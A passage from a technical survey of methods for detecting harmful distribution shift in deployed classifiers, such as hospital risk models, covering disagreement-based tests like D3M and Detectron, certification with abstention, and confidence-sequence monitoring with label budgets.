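The hospital needs to store only the model and the 1,000 results, and each check takes one pass of the inputs through the network plus some random draws. Training and calibration took less than an hour for each data set, although finding good settings took many such runs. D3M would not work on a sealed product such as Epic's, because a hospital cannot add the special final layer. Detectron would not work there either, because it needs the vendor's training data and training method. Nguyen and colleagues note on their project page that D3M does not yet work for language models that classify text by following a prompt.

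The random labels only loosely approximate the predictions of rival classifiers. D3M draws a label separately for each input, so a set of m labels may not match any single classifier that fits the source. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling goes beyond the source-consistent set.

At a temperature of 1, the chance that a drawn label differs from f's is 1 minus f's confidence. For example, if f's confidence is 0.9 on each of 50 inputs, an average of 5 labels will differ, and the highest count in 5,000 repetitions will be about 14. Nguyen and colleagues used this temperature on three of their four data sets. At this setting, D3M in effect tests whether f's confidence has fallen, so it can miss confident mistakes just as average confidence does, including the mistakes on inputs above 1 in the one-dimensional example. The Bayesian final layer is meant to lower f's confidence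 on unfamiliar inputs, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### The false alarm guarantee

The guarantees apply to the ideal version of D3M, with two classes, covariate shift and a true rule that belongs to H. They depend on the largest disagreement with f that any member of the source-consistent set reaches in each domain:

D_P = the maximum over h in H_P of dis_P(f, h),

D_Q = the maximum over h in H_P of dis_Q(f, h).

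The false alarm guarantee covers shifts in which no member of H_P disagrees with f more often on the target than on the source. For these, Nguyen and colleagues state that

false alarm rate ≤ α + (1 − α) · C · exp(d − nε₀²).

Here n is the number of labelled source examples, d is the VC dimension of H, and C is a constant. A rival is included in the set only if its measured source error is at least ε₀ below f's true source error. The exponential term bounds the probability that a bad rival is included by chance.

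As noted earlier, n has to exceed roughly d/ε₀², or the bound is vacuous. For a margin of 0.02, and with C left out, this means

- well over 25,000 examples if d = 10 (about 36,500 to bring the term down to 0.01),
- more than 2.5 billion if d = 1,000,000.

The margin cannot be larger than f's source error, because no rival can have a negative error. A more accurate model therefore needs a smaller margin, and halving the margin quadruples the number of examples needed.

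Most of the networks in the experiments had far too little data for this guarantee. The heart disease data have nine features, and even linear rules on them have a VC dimension of 10, but Ginsberg and colleagues had only 358 patients for training. The CIFAR-10 network had 50,000 training images and, judging by its listed settings, has more than two million weights. A network's VC dimension is usually at least comparable to its number of weights, so the guarantee would require billions of images at a margin of 0.02. The Camelyon17 network comes closest because only its final layer was trained. If its rivals are linear rules on 512 fixed features, a margin of 0.05 requires somewhat more than 205,000 examples, and about 300,000 were available. Even there, the guarantee covers the ideal search, not the random labels that replace it.

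The bound can also fail with unlimited source data. Suppose 4% of source inputs lie in a region where f is wrong and 25 rivals are all right. The target inputs are all spread evenly over 25 other regions, and each rival disagrees with f in a different one. Every rival then disagrees with f on 4% of each domain, so this counts as a harmless shift. In batches of ten inputs, a rival disagrees with f at least twice in only 6% of source batches, so a test at the 10% level can raise an alarm at two disagreements. But in 88% of target batches, at least two inputs fall in the same region, so one rival disagrees with f at least twice and the test raises a false alarm. The published proof mistakenly treats an upper limit on the alarm threshold as a lower limit. If the inputs have not changed, calibration still keeps the false alarm rate close to α.

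### When D3M detects harm

The detection guarantee requires D_Q to be larger than D_P. It gives a detection rate of at least (1 − β)(1 − C · exp(d − nε₀²)), where β is the tolerated chance of a miss, once the number of target inputs m is of the order of

((1 + √δ) / (ξ − 2 err(f; P)))² · (d_P + log(1/β)).

d_P is the VC dimension of the source-consistent set, which can be much smaller than d. The ratio δ = (d_P + log(1/α)) / (d_P + log(1/β)) equals 1 if α = β. As before, ξ is the largest rise in disagreement between f and any one rival. The test needs more target inputs as d_P grows, because the set of rivals is richer, and fewer as ξ grows.

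The formula subtracts twice f's source error because f and a rival can make their mistakes on different source inputs, which allows D_P to be as large as 2 err(f; P). Suppose ξ is 0.10, d_P is 2, and α and β are both 0.1. With constants left out, the formula then gives

- 4,800 target inputs if f's source error is 2%,
- 43,000 if it is 4%,
- no guarantee if it is 5% or more.

In Ginsberg and colleagues' experiments, the CIFAR-10 network had a source error of 13%, so ξ would have to exceed 0.26. Its error rose by 10 percentage points on the new images.

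If D_Q is no larger than D_P, the theory gives a detection rate of only about α, however many inputs the hospital collects. This can happen even when the shift is harmful. In the one-dimensional example with threshold rivals, the source-consistent cut-offs range from 0.38 to 0.42, so D_P is 0.04. Suppose 3% of target inputs fall between 0.40 and 0.42, and none fall between 0.38 and 0.40. Then f's error rises by half, from 0.02 to 0.03, but D_Q is also 0.03, which is below D_P. With large batches, the test will almost never raise an alarm. A test that measured the rise for each rival separately could detect the shift, because the rival at 0.40 disagrees with f on 2% of the source and 3% of the target.

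A lower source error limits how large D_P can be, which makes this failure less likely. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend training f to a low source error before monitoring it.

### Results on three benchmarks

The benchmarks test whether a method detects a harmful shift from very few inputs. The heart disease data use Cleveland and Hungary as the source and Switzerland and Long Beach as the target. The other two targets are the new images of CIFAR-10.1 and the new hospital in Camelyon17. In Ginsberg and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on CIFAR-10.1 and from 93% to 81% on Camelyon17. On the heart data, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.70 for a model built from decision trees, and from 0.85 to 0.42 for a neural network.

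The table gives the percentage of target batches that each method flagged, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on f's class probabilities | 13, 22, 46 | 7, 5, 12 | 16, 38, 87 |
| Domain classifier | 15, 51, 98 | 3, 4, 4 | 11, 59, 59 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9, 12, 27 | 24, 10, 5 | 42, 62, 69 |
| Entropy of five to ten ordinary networks | 13, 32, 64 | 33, 52, 68 | 14, 26, 82 |
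| Detectron, disagreement | 24, 57, 82 | 37, 54, 83 | 97, 100, 96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 45, 88, 100 | 35, 56, 92 | 97, 100, 100 |
| D3M | 38, 25, 69 | 40, 45, 74 | 89, 93, 99 |

Tests based on rivals did much better than the others on Camelyon17 with only ten images. But on the heart data, a plain domain classifier flagged 98% of batches of 50 patients, compared with 82% for Detectron's disagreement version and 69% for D3M. The domain classifier doesn't use f or its mistakes. It can do well here because every target in the table is harmful, so a test that flags every change would score 100%. These results therefore don't show whether a method can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

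D3M's results also varied widely between training runs. On the heart data, the standard deviation of the detection rate over ten runs was 19 percentage points with 10 patients per batch, 28 with 20 and 33 with 50. Two hospitals that trained the same model with different random seeds could therefore get very different detection rates. With 200 inputs per batch, the average detection rate was at least 99% on all three data sets, and the variation nearly disappeared.

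The comparison favours D3M in several ways. Nguyen and colleagues state a significance level of 10%, but their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. At 10%, those methods would probably have detected shifts more often. Nguyen and colleagues' table also leaves out the entropy version of Detectron, which beat D3M in eight of the nine comparisons.

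Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for a high detection rate on harmful shifts, and counted only training runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on fresh source data. A hospital can check false alarms this way before deployment, but it cannot tune the settings for a harmful shift it has not yet seen.

### Deaths in hospital

Records from GEMINI, a Canadian hospital research programme, provide a test with both harmless and harmful shifts. They cover more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with about 900 features per patient. The model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. D3M checked batches of 200 patients.

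For the harmless shift, Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on patients admitted before mid-2017 and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Patients and treatments changed, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the model's AUROC hardly fell. Nguyen and colleagues report that D3M raised few alarms, while methods that measure the distance between distributions often flagged these changes. This is better evidence that D3M can ignore a harmless change than the benchmark results are.

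To test a harmful shift, a model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, and a growing share of the test patients was replaced with people over 85. As the share grew, the model's AUROC fell clearly and D3M raised more alarms. The other methods also detected this shift, so D3M's main advantage on these data was that it raised few false alarms over time.

Whether the change over time was harmless depends on the measure. Nguyen and colleagues define harm as any rise in f's error, but here they judged it by AUROC. The death rate was 3.6% in the second half of 2017 and 4.5% in the first half of 2020. A model that always predicted survival would have had an AUROC of 0.5 in both periods, but its error would have risen by a quarter, so the shift would be harmful by their formal definition.

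### What an alarm means

Both tests define harm in terms of disagreement between models, so an alarm shows that f's performance is uncertain but doesn't show that it has fallen. Nguyen and colleagues likewise explain that a shift counts as deteriorating if "we are uncertain of the performance of f".

In the one-dimensional example, the ideal version of D3M with interval rivals will almost always flag a large enough batch, because some intervals disagree with f on the half of the target above 1. If the true rule is a threshold, f's error has fallen from 0.02 to 0. The false alarm guarantee does not cover this case, since some rivals disagree with f more often on the target. Under the theorem, this alarm is a correct detection, although it is a false alarm for the hospital.

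Nguyen and colleagues try to close this gap with a lemma. Suppose the true rule is the same in both domains, the total variation distance is at most κ, and ε is f's source error. They claim that disagreement-based harm and a real rise in f's error are equivalent whenever a rival satisfies

dis_Q(f, h) − dis_P(f, h) ≥ 2(κ + ε).

This condition cannot hold for a real shift. The probability that f and h disagree, like that of any event, can differ between the domains by at most the total variation distance κ, so the left side is at most κ, while the right side is at least 2κ. In the one-dimensional example, κ is 0.5 and ε is 0.02, so disagreement would have to rise by 1.04, but a probability can rise by at most 1. The claimed equivalence does not follow, and the latest version of the paper still contains the lemma in this form.

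If H contains the true rule, f's error can rise by at most ξ, even without the condition. So if no source-consistent rival disagrees with f more often on the target than on the source, f has not become worse. The reverse is not true, because the interval rivals show that a rival can disagree with f more often on the target even when f has not become worse.

A tighter calculation does not rescue it. For any rival h,

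err(f; Q) − err(f; P) ≥ [dis_Q(f, h) − dis_P(f, h)] − err(h; Q) − err(h; P).

A rise in disagreement therefore proves harm if it exceeds the rival's combined error on the two domains, but measuring the rival's error on the target requires labels from it. Without them, the total variation distance implies only that err(h; Q) is at most err(h; P) + κ. With this limit, the guaranteed rise in f's error is at most −2 err(h; P), which is never positive, so harm cannot be proved this way with any rival, however strongly it disagrees with f.

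An alarm is still a good reason to collect labels and check the model before withdrawing it. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and Detectron quickly raised an alarm on photographs of people with other skin tones. They warn that such alarms could lead developers to withhold a model from a group of people instead of collecting more diverse data, and that the group might then receive worse care.

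## Certifying a low target error or refusing

Under strong enough assumptions, disagreement between models can prove that the target error is low, though it cannot prove that the error has risen. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defines an algorithm that must either guarantee a low error or refuse. The algorithm receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and trains its own classifier f. It then either accepts and outputs f, or rejects the whole target. Except with a small probability δ, two conditions must hold.

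- *Soundness*: if the algorithm accepts, f's target error is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the algorithm accepts.

An algorithm that always rejects would be sound but not complete. The definition limits false alarms only on unchanged inputs, so the algorithm may still reject when the inputs have changed harmlessly.

In the basic version, one rule in the model class H gives the correct labels in both domains, and the source inputs follow a known distribution, such as a standard bell curve for every feature. The target inputs can follow any distribution. This setting is usually called *TDS learning* for short.

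### The disagreement region

The simplest algorithm has three steps.

1. Learn a classifier f that disagrees with the true rule on at most a small share ε′ of source inputs.
2. Find the *disagreement region*. It contains every input to which some member of H gives a different label from f, even though that member disagrees with f on at most ε′ of the source.
3. Reject if more than a share ε of the target inputs fall in this region. Otherwise accept.

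The true rule is one of the members considered in step 2, so f can be wrong only inside the region. The algorithm is complete if the region is small on the source.

In the one-dimensional example, f has its cut-off at 0.42, and ε′ can be 0.02. With thresholds, the region runs from 0.40 to 0.44. No target inputs lie there, so the algorithm accepts. With intervals, a member of H can also stop giving label 1 anywhere from 0.98 upwards. The region then also includes everything above 0.98, which is 52% of the target, so the algorithm rejects. If the correct label drops back to 0 above 1, rejecting is right, and the certificate based on thresholds is false.

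With pairs of intervals, the algorithm rejects even unchanged data. A member of this class can leave a gap of width 0.02 anywhere above 0.42, or add a stretch of label 1 of that width anywhere below it, so the region contains every input. The region includes an input if any rival differs from f there, but the true rule is only one rival and differs from f on at most 2% of the source.

Linear classifiers, which this literature calls *halfspaces*, can cause the same problem. Suppose there are 100 features, and the true rule gives label 1 only to inputs more than 10 units from the centre in one particular direction. Only about one source input in 10²³ has label 1, so the labels give no information about the direction. Yet about half of all source inputs are more than 10 units from the centre, and a halfspace pointing towards any one of them would label it 1, so the region contains about half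 of the source. Klivans and colleagues show that the number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with the number of features. The method works well for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre, because ordinary source labels are enough to find their direction.

### Matching averages

For a rule that almost always gives the same label, it is enough to check that the target has few inputs far from the centre. Suppose the input is one measurement x that follows a standard bell curve on the source, and the true rule gives label 1 when x exceeds 4. The learner sees almost only zeros and outputs "always 0". Its target error is the share of target inputs above 4. For every x,

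0 ≤ true label ≤ x⁴ / 256.

The source average of x⁴ is 3, so the upper limit, x⁴/256, averages 3/256, or 1.2%. If x⁴ also averages 3 on the target, at most 1.2% of target inputs exceed 4, however else the target differs from the source. With many features, matching the averages of all products of up to four features gives the same limit in every direction. If the cut-off is closer than 4, at least one source input in about 32,000 has label 1, and a large sample contains enough of them to locate the boundary.

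Here 0 and x⁴/256 are *sandwiching polynomials*. In general, these are two polynomials, p_low and p_up, that enclose the true rule y* between them at every possible input and have a small average gap on the source. A single polynomial that is close to y* on average over the source is not enough, because it could still be far from y* on the target inputs.

Decision trees on yes-or-no features show what polynomial degree is enough. Suppose each source feature is an independent coin toss and the tree has 16 leaves. Cutting the tree off after nine questions cuts at most 16 branches, and an input reaches each with probability 1/512, so the cut affects at most 16/512, or about 3.1%, of source inputs. Giving those inputs label 0 yields p_low, and giving them label 1 yields p_up. Both are polynomials of degree at most 9, because each path in the shortened tree is a product of at most nine features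 or their negations. For a tree with s leaves, a degree of about log₂(s/ε) is enough to keep the affected fraction of source inputs below ε.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, restate a test from 2024 that uses such polynomials to check any given classifier f. The test compares source and target averages of products of features, both on their own and multiplied by f(x). Write E_P and E_Q for averages over the source and the target. If all the averages match, then

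err(f; Q) = E_Q[f(1 − y*)] + E_Q[(1 − f)y*]

≤ E_Q[f(1 − p_low)] + E_Q[(1 − f)p_up]

≈ E_P[f(1 − p_low)] + E_P[(1 − f)p_up]

≤ err(f; P) + E_P[p_up − p_low].

The second line holds on any target because the polynomials enclose y* everywhere. The third uses the matching averages, and the last replaces the polynomials with y*, which adds a term for the gap between them. The polynomials only have to exist, so nobody needs to find them. The test uses only f's labels, so in principle a hospital could apply it to a product whose internals it can't inspect, provided the vendor disclosed the source averages.

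The original algorithm of Klivans and colleagues compares only averages of the inputs and trains its own classifier by fitting a polynomial to the source labels. Its proof works only if the average *squared* gap is small, which requires polynomials of much higher degree for some classes.

### Abstaining on single inputs

Rejecting the whole target can mean discarding a model that works for most patients. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) had earlier proposed *PQ learning*, which refuses individual inputs instead. The algorithm outputs a classifier f and a set of inputs on which f abstains. The fraction of target inputs that f misclassifies without abstaining must be small, and so must the fraction of source inputs on which it abstains.

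Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier f on the source. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with f on the source examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the target inputs. If it finds one, f abstains wherever the two disagree, and the search repeats on the remaining inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. To find the second classifier, Rejectron trains on n + 1 copies of each source example, labeled by f, and on the target inputs with the opposite of f's labels. Detectron later used nearly the same weighting.

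In the one-dimensional example with intervals, one rival stops giving label 1 at the largest source input. This rival agrees with f on the source and disagrees with it on everything above 1. So f abstains on the half of the target above 1 and labels the other half correctly, whereas the disagreement-region algorithm rejects the whole target.

Rejectron also avoids the false alarm that pairs of intervals raised when all target inputs lay between 0.70 and 0.72. A rival that matches f on every source example in that range can differ from f there only in a narrow gap between two neighbouring examples.

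Let V be the VC dimension of H, with n source examples and n target inputs. If the labels are noise-free, then with probability at least 1 − δ, f abstains on at most a share ε* of the source and makes unflagged mistakes on at most 2ε* of the target, where

ε* = √(8V ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For intervals and δ = 5%, ε* is 0.13 with 10,000 examples from each domain and 0.015 with a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the rate √(V/n) is the best possible in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Without a shift, the error falls roughly as V/n.

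The rate at which f abstains on the target has no fixed limit, since the target may lie entirely outside the source, but it is at most ε* plus the total variation distance between the two. When noise makes even the best rule wrong on 1% of each domain, no algorithm can guarantee that the unflagged error and the rate of abstention on the source both stay below 3.5%.

### What certification costs

Rejectron relies on finding the best-fitting member of H, and this can take impractically long even for simple classes. Later work aims for algorithms with provable running times. In the table, d is the number of features, O(·) leaves out constant factors, and Õ(·) also leaves out logarithmic factors. An *intersection* of k halfspaces gives label 1 only where all k do, and a *shallow circuit* combines yes-or-no features through a few layers of AND, OR and NOT. "Balanced" means each label covers at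 least a share ε of the source.

The results for noise-free intersections come from *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024). The result for circuits comes from Chandrasekaran and colleagues, and the other results come from the original paper by Klivans and colleagues.

| Model class | Source inputs | Must labels be noise-free? | Running time | Target inputs needed |
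|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the centre | Log-concave (a family that includes bell curves) | No | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | About d⁴/ε² |
| All halfspaces | Bell curve | Yes | d^O(log 1/ε) | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Bell curve or coin tosses | No | d^Õ(1/ε²) | At most the running time |
| Intersections of k halfspaces through the centre | Bell curve, balanced | Yes | (dk/ε)^O(k) + d(k/ε)^O(k²) | Polynomial in d, k and 1/ε |
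| Intersections of any k halfspaces | Bell curve or coin tosses | No | d^Õ(k⁶/ε²) | At most the running time |
| Decision trees of size s | Coin tosses | No | d^O(log(s/ε)) | At most the running time |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | Coin tosses | No | d^((log s)^O(t)) for a fixed ε | At most the running time |

When labels may be noisy, the certified error also includes a multiple of the joint error λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this.

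The faster algorithm for intersections uses source labels to find the few directions that matter. It then makes a short list of candidate intersections that fit the source well, at least one of which has low target error. If all the candidates nearly agree on the target inputs, they must all have low error there, and the algorithm can output any of them.

For neural networks, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues published guarantees that can be certified efficiently in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025).

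### Classes that resist certification

Some classes are much harder to certify than to learn. A *monotone* rule never changes its label from 1 to 0 when a feature changes from no to yes. Without a shift, known algorithms learn such rules on d features to a fixed error in about 2^√d time, but Klivans and colleagues prove that certification takes 2^Ω(d) time, where Ω(d) means at least a constant multiple of d. Ignoring constants, a rule with 100 features takes about 1,000 steps to learn and 10³⁰ to certify. The same gap exists for convex regions.

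For halfspaces, the lower bounds cover *statistical-query* algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages of functions they choose. These include most common methods, such as gradient descent and moment matching. The paper on intersections proves that such an algorithm needs d^Ω̃(log 1/ε) steps to certify a single halfspace when ε is very small compared with 1/d, even with noise-free labels. This bound nearly matches the running time in the table.

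The hard case is again a source with almost no positive labels. The true boundary could then be far out in any direction, so the algorithm must check that the target has few distant inputs in every direction. The proof constructs a target that follows a bell curve in all directions except a hidden one, where it has extra inputs far out, yet its low-degree averages match the source's exactly. For one halfspace, a balanced source rules this case out, but for intersections of two halfspaces, a similar bound holds even when the source is balanced.

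All the running times in the table assume a particular kind of source distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that efficient algorithms need some such assumption, provided that certain problems widely believed to be intractable really are. Without any assumption about the source, rejecting whole targets is as hard as abstaining on single inputs, which earlier work had linked to those problems.

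The proof uses a rejection to build a test for single inputs. If an algorithm accepts m source inputs but rejects m target inputs, then replacing the source inputs with target inputs one at a time must change its answer at some step. At least one replacement shifts the probability of acceptance by order 1/m, which gives a weak test of whether a single input comes from the source. Combining many such tests divides the inputs into regions. The new algorithm abstains where nearly all inputs come from the target and uses the certified classifier where the original algorithm accepts. It can give any label where nearly all inputs come from the source, because so few target inputs are there.

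### A stricter definition, and its link to distinguishers

Stavropoulos argues that the usual definition for noisy labels is too weak. Let opt be the lowest source error of any member of H. If nothing has shifted, λ is 2 · opt, and the definition allows an error of λ + opt + ε = 3 · opt + ε. The goal in ordinary learning with noisy labels is opt + ε, which is much harder to reach. The new definition, from November 2026, keeps completeness but replaces soundness with the requirement that the shift multiaccuracy error be at most ε. For every h in H, f's disagreement with h on the target can then exceed h's source error by at most ε.

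This gives a much higher lower bound for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs. When nothing has shifted, an algorithm that meets the new definition produces a multiaccurate predictor on the source. Another result from 2026 converts such a predictor into a classifier with source error of at most opt + O(√ε). Statistical-query algorithms need d^Ω(1/a²) steps to reach opt + a, so setting a = √ε gives a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) steps. The best known algorithm takes d^Õ(1/ε²). With 100 features, ε = 0.1 and every constant in the exponents assumed to be 1, the lower bound is 10²⁰ steps and the best known algorithm takes 10²⁰⁰. The noise-free algorithm under the original definition takes about 40,000.

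Stavropoulos also shows that certification in this sense needs about as much data as testing the inputs against the distinguishers in H, the problem Bun and colleagues studied. Their tester checks whether any rule in H gives label 1 more or less often on the target than on the source. Certification requires checking whether any rule's *disagreement with f* has changed, which takes at most three checks.

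1. Run the tester on the target sample.
2. Run it on a modified sample. Each target input that f labels 1 stays with probability ½, and a source input takes the place of every other one. The replacements are drawn so that a sample from an unchanged target would still look like the source.
3. Compare how often f gives label 1 in the two domains.

If all three checks pass, no rule's disagreement with f can have changed much. Step 2 uses the modified sample to isolate changes among the inputs that f labels 1, because the tester cannot separate those changes by itself.

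Conversely, any certifying algorithm can serve as a tester. If the algorithm accepts when every source example is labeled 1, f must label nearly all target inputs 1, because the rule "always 1" has no source error. For every rule in H, label 0 is therefore at most 2ε more frequent on the target than on the source. If H also contains the opposite of each of its rules, the same limit applies to label 1.

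The sample size therefore depends on the Rademacher complexity of H on the source, as in testing. Apart from constants and powers of 1/ε, the upper and lower bounds are the same as for the tester, with a quadratic gap between them. The lower bound holds even when the source labels are noise-free.

The stricter guarantee also forces more rejections. In the one-dimensional example, the threshold at 0.4 has no source error and labels every target input 1. The threshold at 1.5 is wrong on 60% of the source and labels every target input 0. A classifier can disagree with the first threshold on at most ε of the target and with the second on at most 0.6 + ε only if ε is at least 0.2. With a smaller ε, the algorithm has to reject a target that the disagreement-region method correctly accepts.

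### Tolerating small shifts

A test that matches averages can reject because of a tiny shift. In the earlier example, suppose a recording error gives one target patient in 10,000 the value x = 20. The average of x⁴ rises from 3 to about 19, and the test rejects, yet these patients can raise any classifier's error by at most 0.01 percentage points.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) solves this by removing outliers. The procedure looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the target than on the source. It then finds a cut-off above which nearly all inputs come from the target, removes those inputs and repeats the search. In the example, it could remove all values above 5 or below −5, which account for one target input in 10,000 but only about one source input in 1.7 million. It is enough that the average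 squares on the remaining inputs are not much larger than on the source, so the averages do not have to match exactly.

The resulting certifier accepts whenever the total variation distance is at most a constant multiple of ε. For halfspaces, intersections and decision trees with noisy labels, the running times have the same form as in the table, so tolerance adds little running time. The same filter can also be used to abstain on single inputs, though for noisy halfspaces the running time rises to d^Õ(1/ε⁴).

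Chandrasekaran and colleagues changed the filter so that it looks separately at the inputs that f labels 1 and those it labels 0. It then needs only a small average gap between the sandwiching polynomials, not a small squared gap. For rules of the form "any of these s combinations of symptoms", the exponent of d falls from about √s to about (log s)². If f may abstain on a share η of the source, its unflagged target error is at most

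λ_Q + (λ_P + opt) / η + ε,

where λ_P and λ_Q are the source and target parts of λ. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of each domain and η is 10%, the bound is 21% plus ε, so a little noise is enough to make the guarantee weak.

### From theory to use

Hospital data do not meet the conditions in the table, because symptoms are not independent coin tosses and laboratory values rarely follow a bell curve in every direction. Klivans and colleagues note that, for halfspaces through the centre, an algorithm can also test the assumption about the source, but it must then reject sources that fail the test.

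The computations are also too large for most uses. For the tree with 16 leaves, 50 features give about 3.2 billion products of up to nine features. The original algorithm has to match products of up to 18 features because it relies on squared gaps.

Completeness offers little protection against needless refusals, because a new hospital's patients almost always differ somewhat from the old one's. A certifier could reject every new hospital whose shift is larger than the small ones that tolerant versions accept, and still be complete. Accepting can also be unsafe, because a noise-free certificate assumes that the correct labels follow the same rule in both domains. It could not have protected Michigan from a different definition of sepsis.

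A rough version of abstention is already practical. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters, tested them on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, and used a domain classifier to decide when to abstain. At a suitable setting, the method rejected few source images and left few errors among the accepted target images. The method also worked when half of the target was thousands of near-copies of a few misclassified images. SelectiveNet, which decides when to abstain without looking at the target, did well on the capitals but got all of the near-copies wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues share Ginsberg and colleagues' concern about groups of people missing from the training data, and advise against using their method in such cases.

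## Monitoring over time and spending a budget of labels

The tests and certificates so far judge one batch of target inputs, but a hospital may use a model for years. If it tests a fresh batch every month at the 5% significance level and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

Adding each month's patients to a growing sample slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't prevent them. A test repeated at a fixed significance level on a growing sample will eventually raise one. A Bonferroni correction, which lowers the level to 0.4% a month, keeps the yearly risk below 5%. But it requires fixing the number of tests in advance, and it makes each test more likely to miss a real change.

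### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% lower bound on an error rate is reliable only at a sample size chosen beforehand. A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that are all correct simultaneously with 95% probability. The hospital can therefore check the bound after every label and stop at any time.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) uses this idea to test whether a shift is harmful. The test needs labels from the target domain, which may arrive late.

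1. From labelled source data, compute an upper bound U on f's source error that fails with probability at most δ_S.
2. As target labels arrive, compute a lower bound L on f's average target error so far. Take it from a confidence sequence whose chance of ever failing is at most δ_T.
3. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

If the average target error never exceeds the source error by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T, because a false alarm requires one of the two bounds to fail. The proof doesn't depend on the kind of shift, so it covers concept shift and targets that keep changing.

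For example, suppose f made 200 mistakes on 2,000 source examples, and the hospital tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points. With δ_S = 2.5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives U = 0.10 + √(ln 40 / 4,000) = 0.13, so the alarm threshold is 18.0%. Each month the hospital labels 200 patients chosen at random. A simple confidence sequence gives month k a share 6/(π²k²) of δ_T, which is also 2.5%. The shares of all future months add up to 1, and the margin after month k is

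√(ln(π²k² / (6 × 0.025)) / (400k)).

| Month | Mistakes in 200 new labels | Error so far | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 24.0% | 10.2 points | 13.8% |
| 2 | 52 | 25.0% | 8.3 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 49 | 24.8% | 7.3 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 53 | 25.3% | 6.6 | 18.7% |

The alarm comes in month 4, after 800 labels.

Sharper bounds need fewer labels. One kind comes from an imaginary gambler who starts with one coin and bets that the error is above 18%. Each mistake by f multiplies the gambler's money by 1.41, and each correct answer by 0.91. If the error is exactly 18%, the average factor is 0.18 × 1.41 + 0.82 × 0.91 = 1, so the game is fair. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that the money in a fair game ever reaches 40 times the starting amount is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. If the error is 25%, the money typically grows by 1.5% per label and reaches 40 coins after about 240 labels. Betting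 gave the most powerful tests in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, but their betting bound assumes the target error stays constant. For a changing error, they use another bound that also adapts to the variance of the data.

They tried the method on a network trained on clean handwritten digits, testing for a 10-point rise in error on altered digits. Only moving the digit within the image consistently raised an alarm, although people would probably consider it the least harmful of the alterations tried.

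The test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long good period delays the alarm. If the error in the example stays at 10% for a year and then jumps to 25%, the lower bound takes about 30 months to cross the threshold, instead of four. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any of them does. This weakens the guarantee, which then covers only the average time to a false alarm. For tests at level δ, that average is at least 1/δ steps, or 20 months with monthly steps and δ = 5%.

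A less demanding remedy is to restart the confidence sequence at fixed intervals. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), a paper on comparing an old model with its update, tested restarts every 2,000 examples with bounds meant to fail in at most 5% of windows. They failed in 0.01% of windows under gradual drift and in 6.5% under deliberately difficult sudden bursts. Without restarts, bounds on the same data missed the moving average 6.3% of the time under gradual drift and 15.6% under bursts. Shorter windows follow changes more closely but use more labels.

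### What labels cost for one fixed model

For a single check, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of random target labels needed for a one-sided margin ε with failure probability δ:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of 5 points at 95% confidence requires 600 labels. The formula doesn't involve VC dimension, so this number is the same for a single cut-off and a network with a billion weights. By contrast, the guarantee for the ideal version of D3M can require billions of source labels for a rich class, and it assumes that the class contains the true rule. Labeling a random sample of target points doesn't require choosing a class of possible truths, because the labels show where f is wrong.

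When labels are used to choose a model, the number needed depends on the model class. Bounding the errors of 1,000 candidate models at once, with the same margin and confidence, takes about 2,000 labels. For an infinite class, the number grows with the VC dimension. A hospital that retrains f on its new labels therefore needs separate labels to test the retrained model.

Rare outcomes also require more labels. At Michigan, 6.6% of hospitalizations involved sepsis, so labelling 600 at random would yield about 40 sepsis cases. The margin for the share of cases the model misses would then be 19 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 600 sepsis cases, or about 9,000 labelled hospitalizations.

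### Predicting errors instead of observing them

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace target labels with a second model that predicts where f is wrong. They use labelled source data to choose a score above which this model flags an input as a likely mistake. After deployment, they use a confidence sequence to track the share of inputs flagged.

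Suppose the predictor flags 8% of source inputs, and f is wrong on 6% while the other 2% are false flags. If the predictor later flags 20% of target inputs, subtracting the 2% suggests that f is wrong on at least 18% of target inputs. This holds only if false flags are no more common on the target than on the source. If they have risen to 14%, the flags are correct on only 6% of target inputs, and the alarm may be false.

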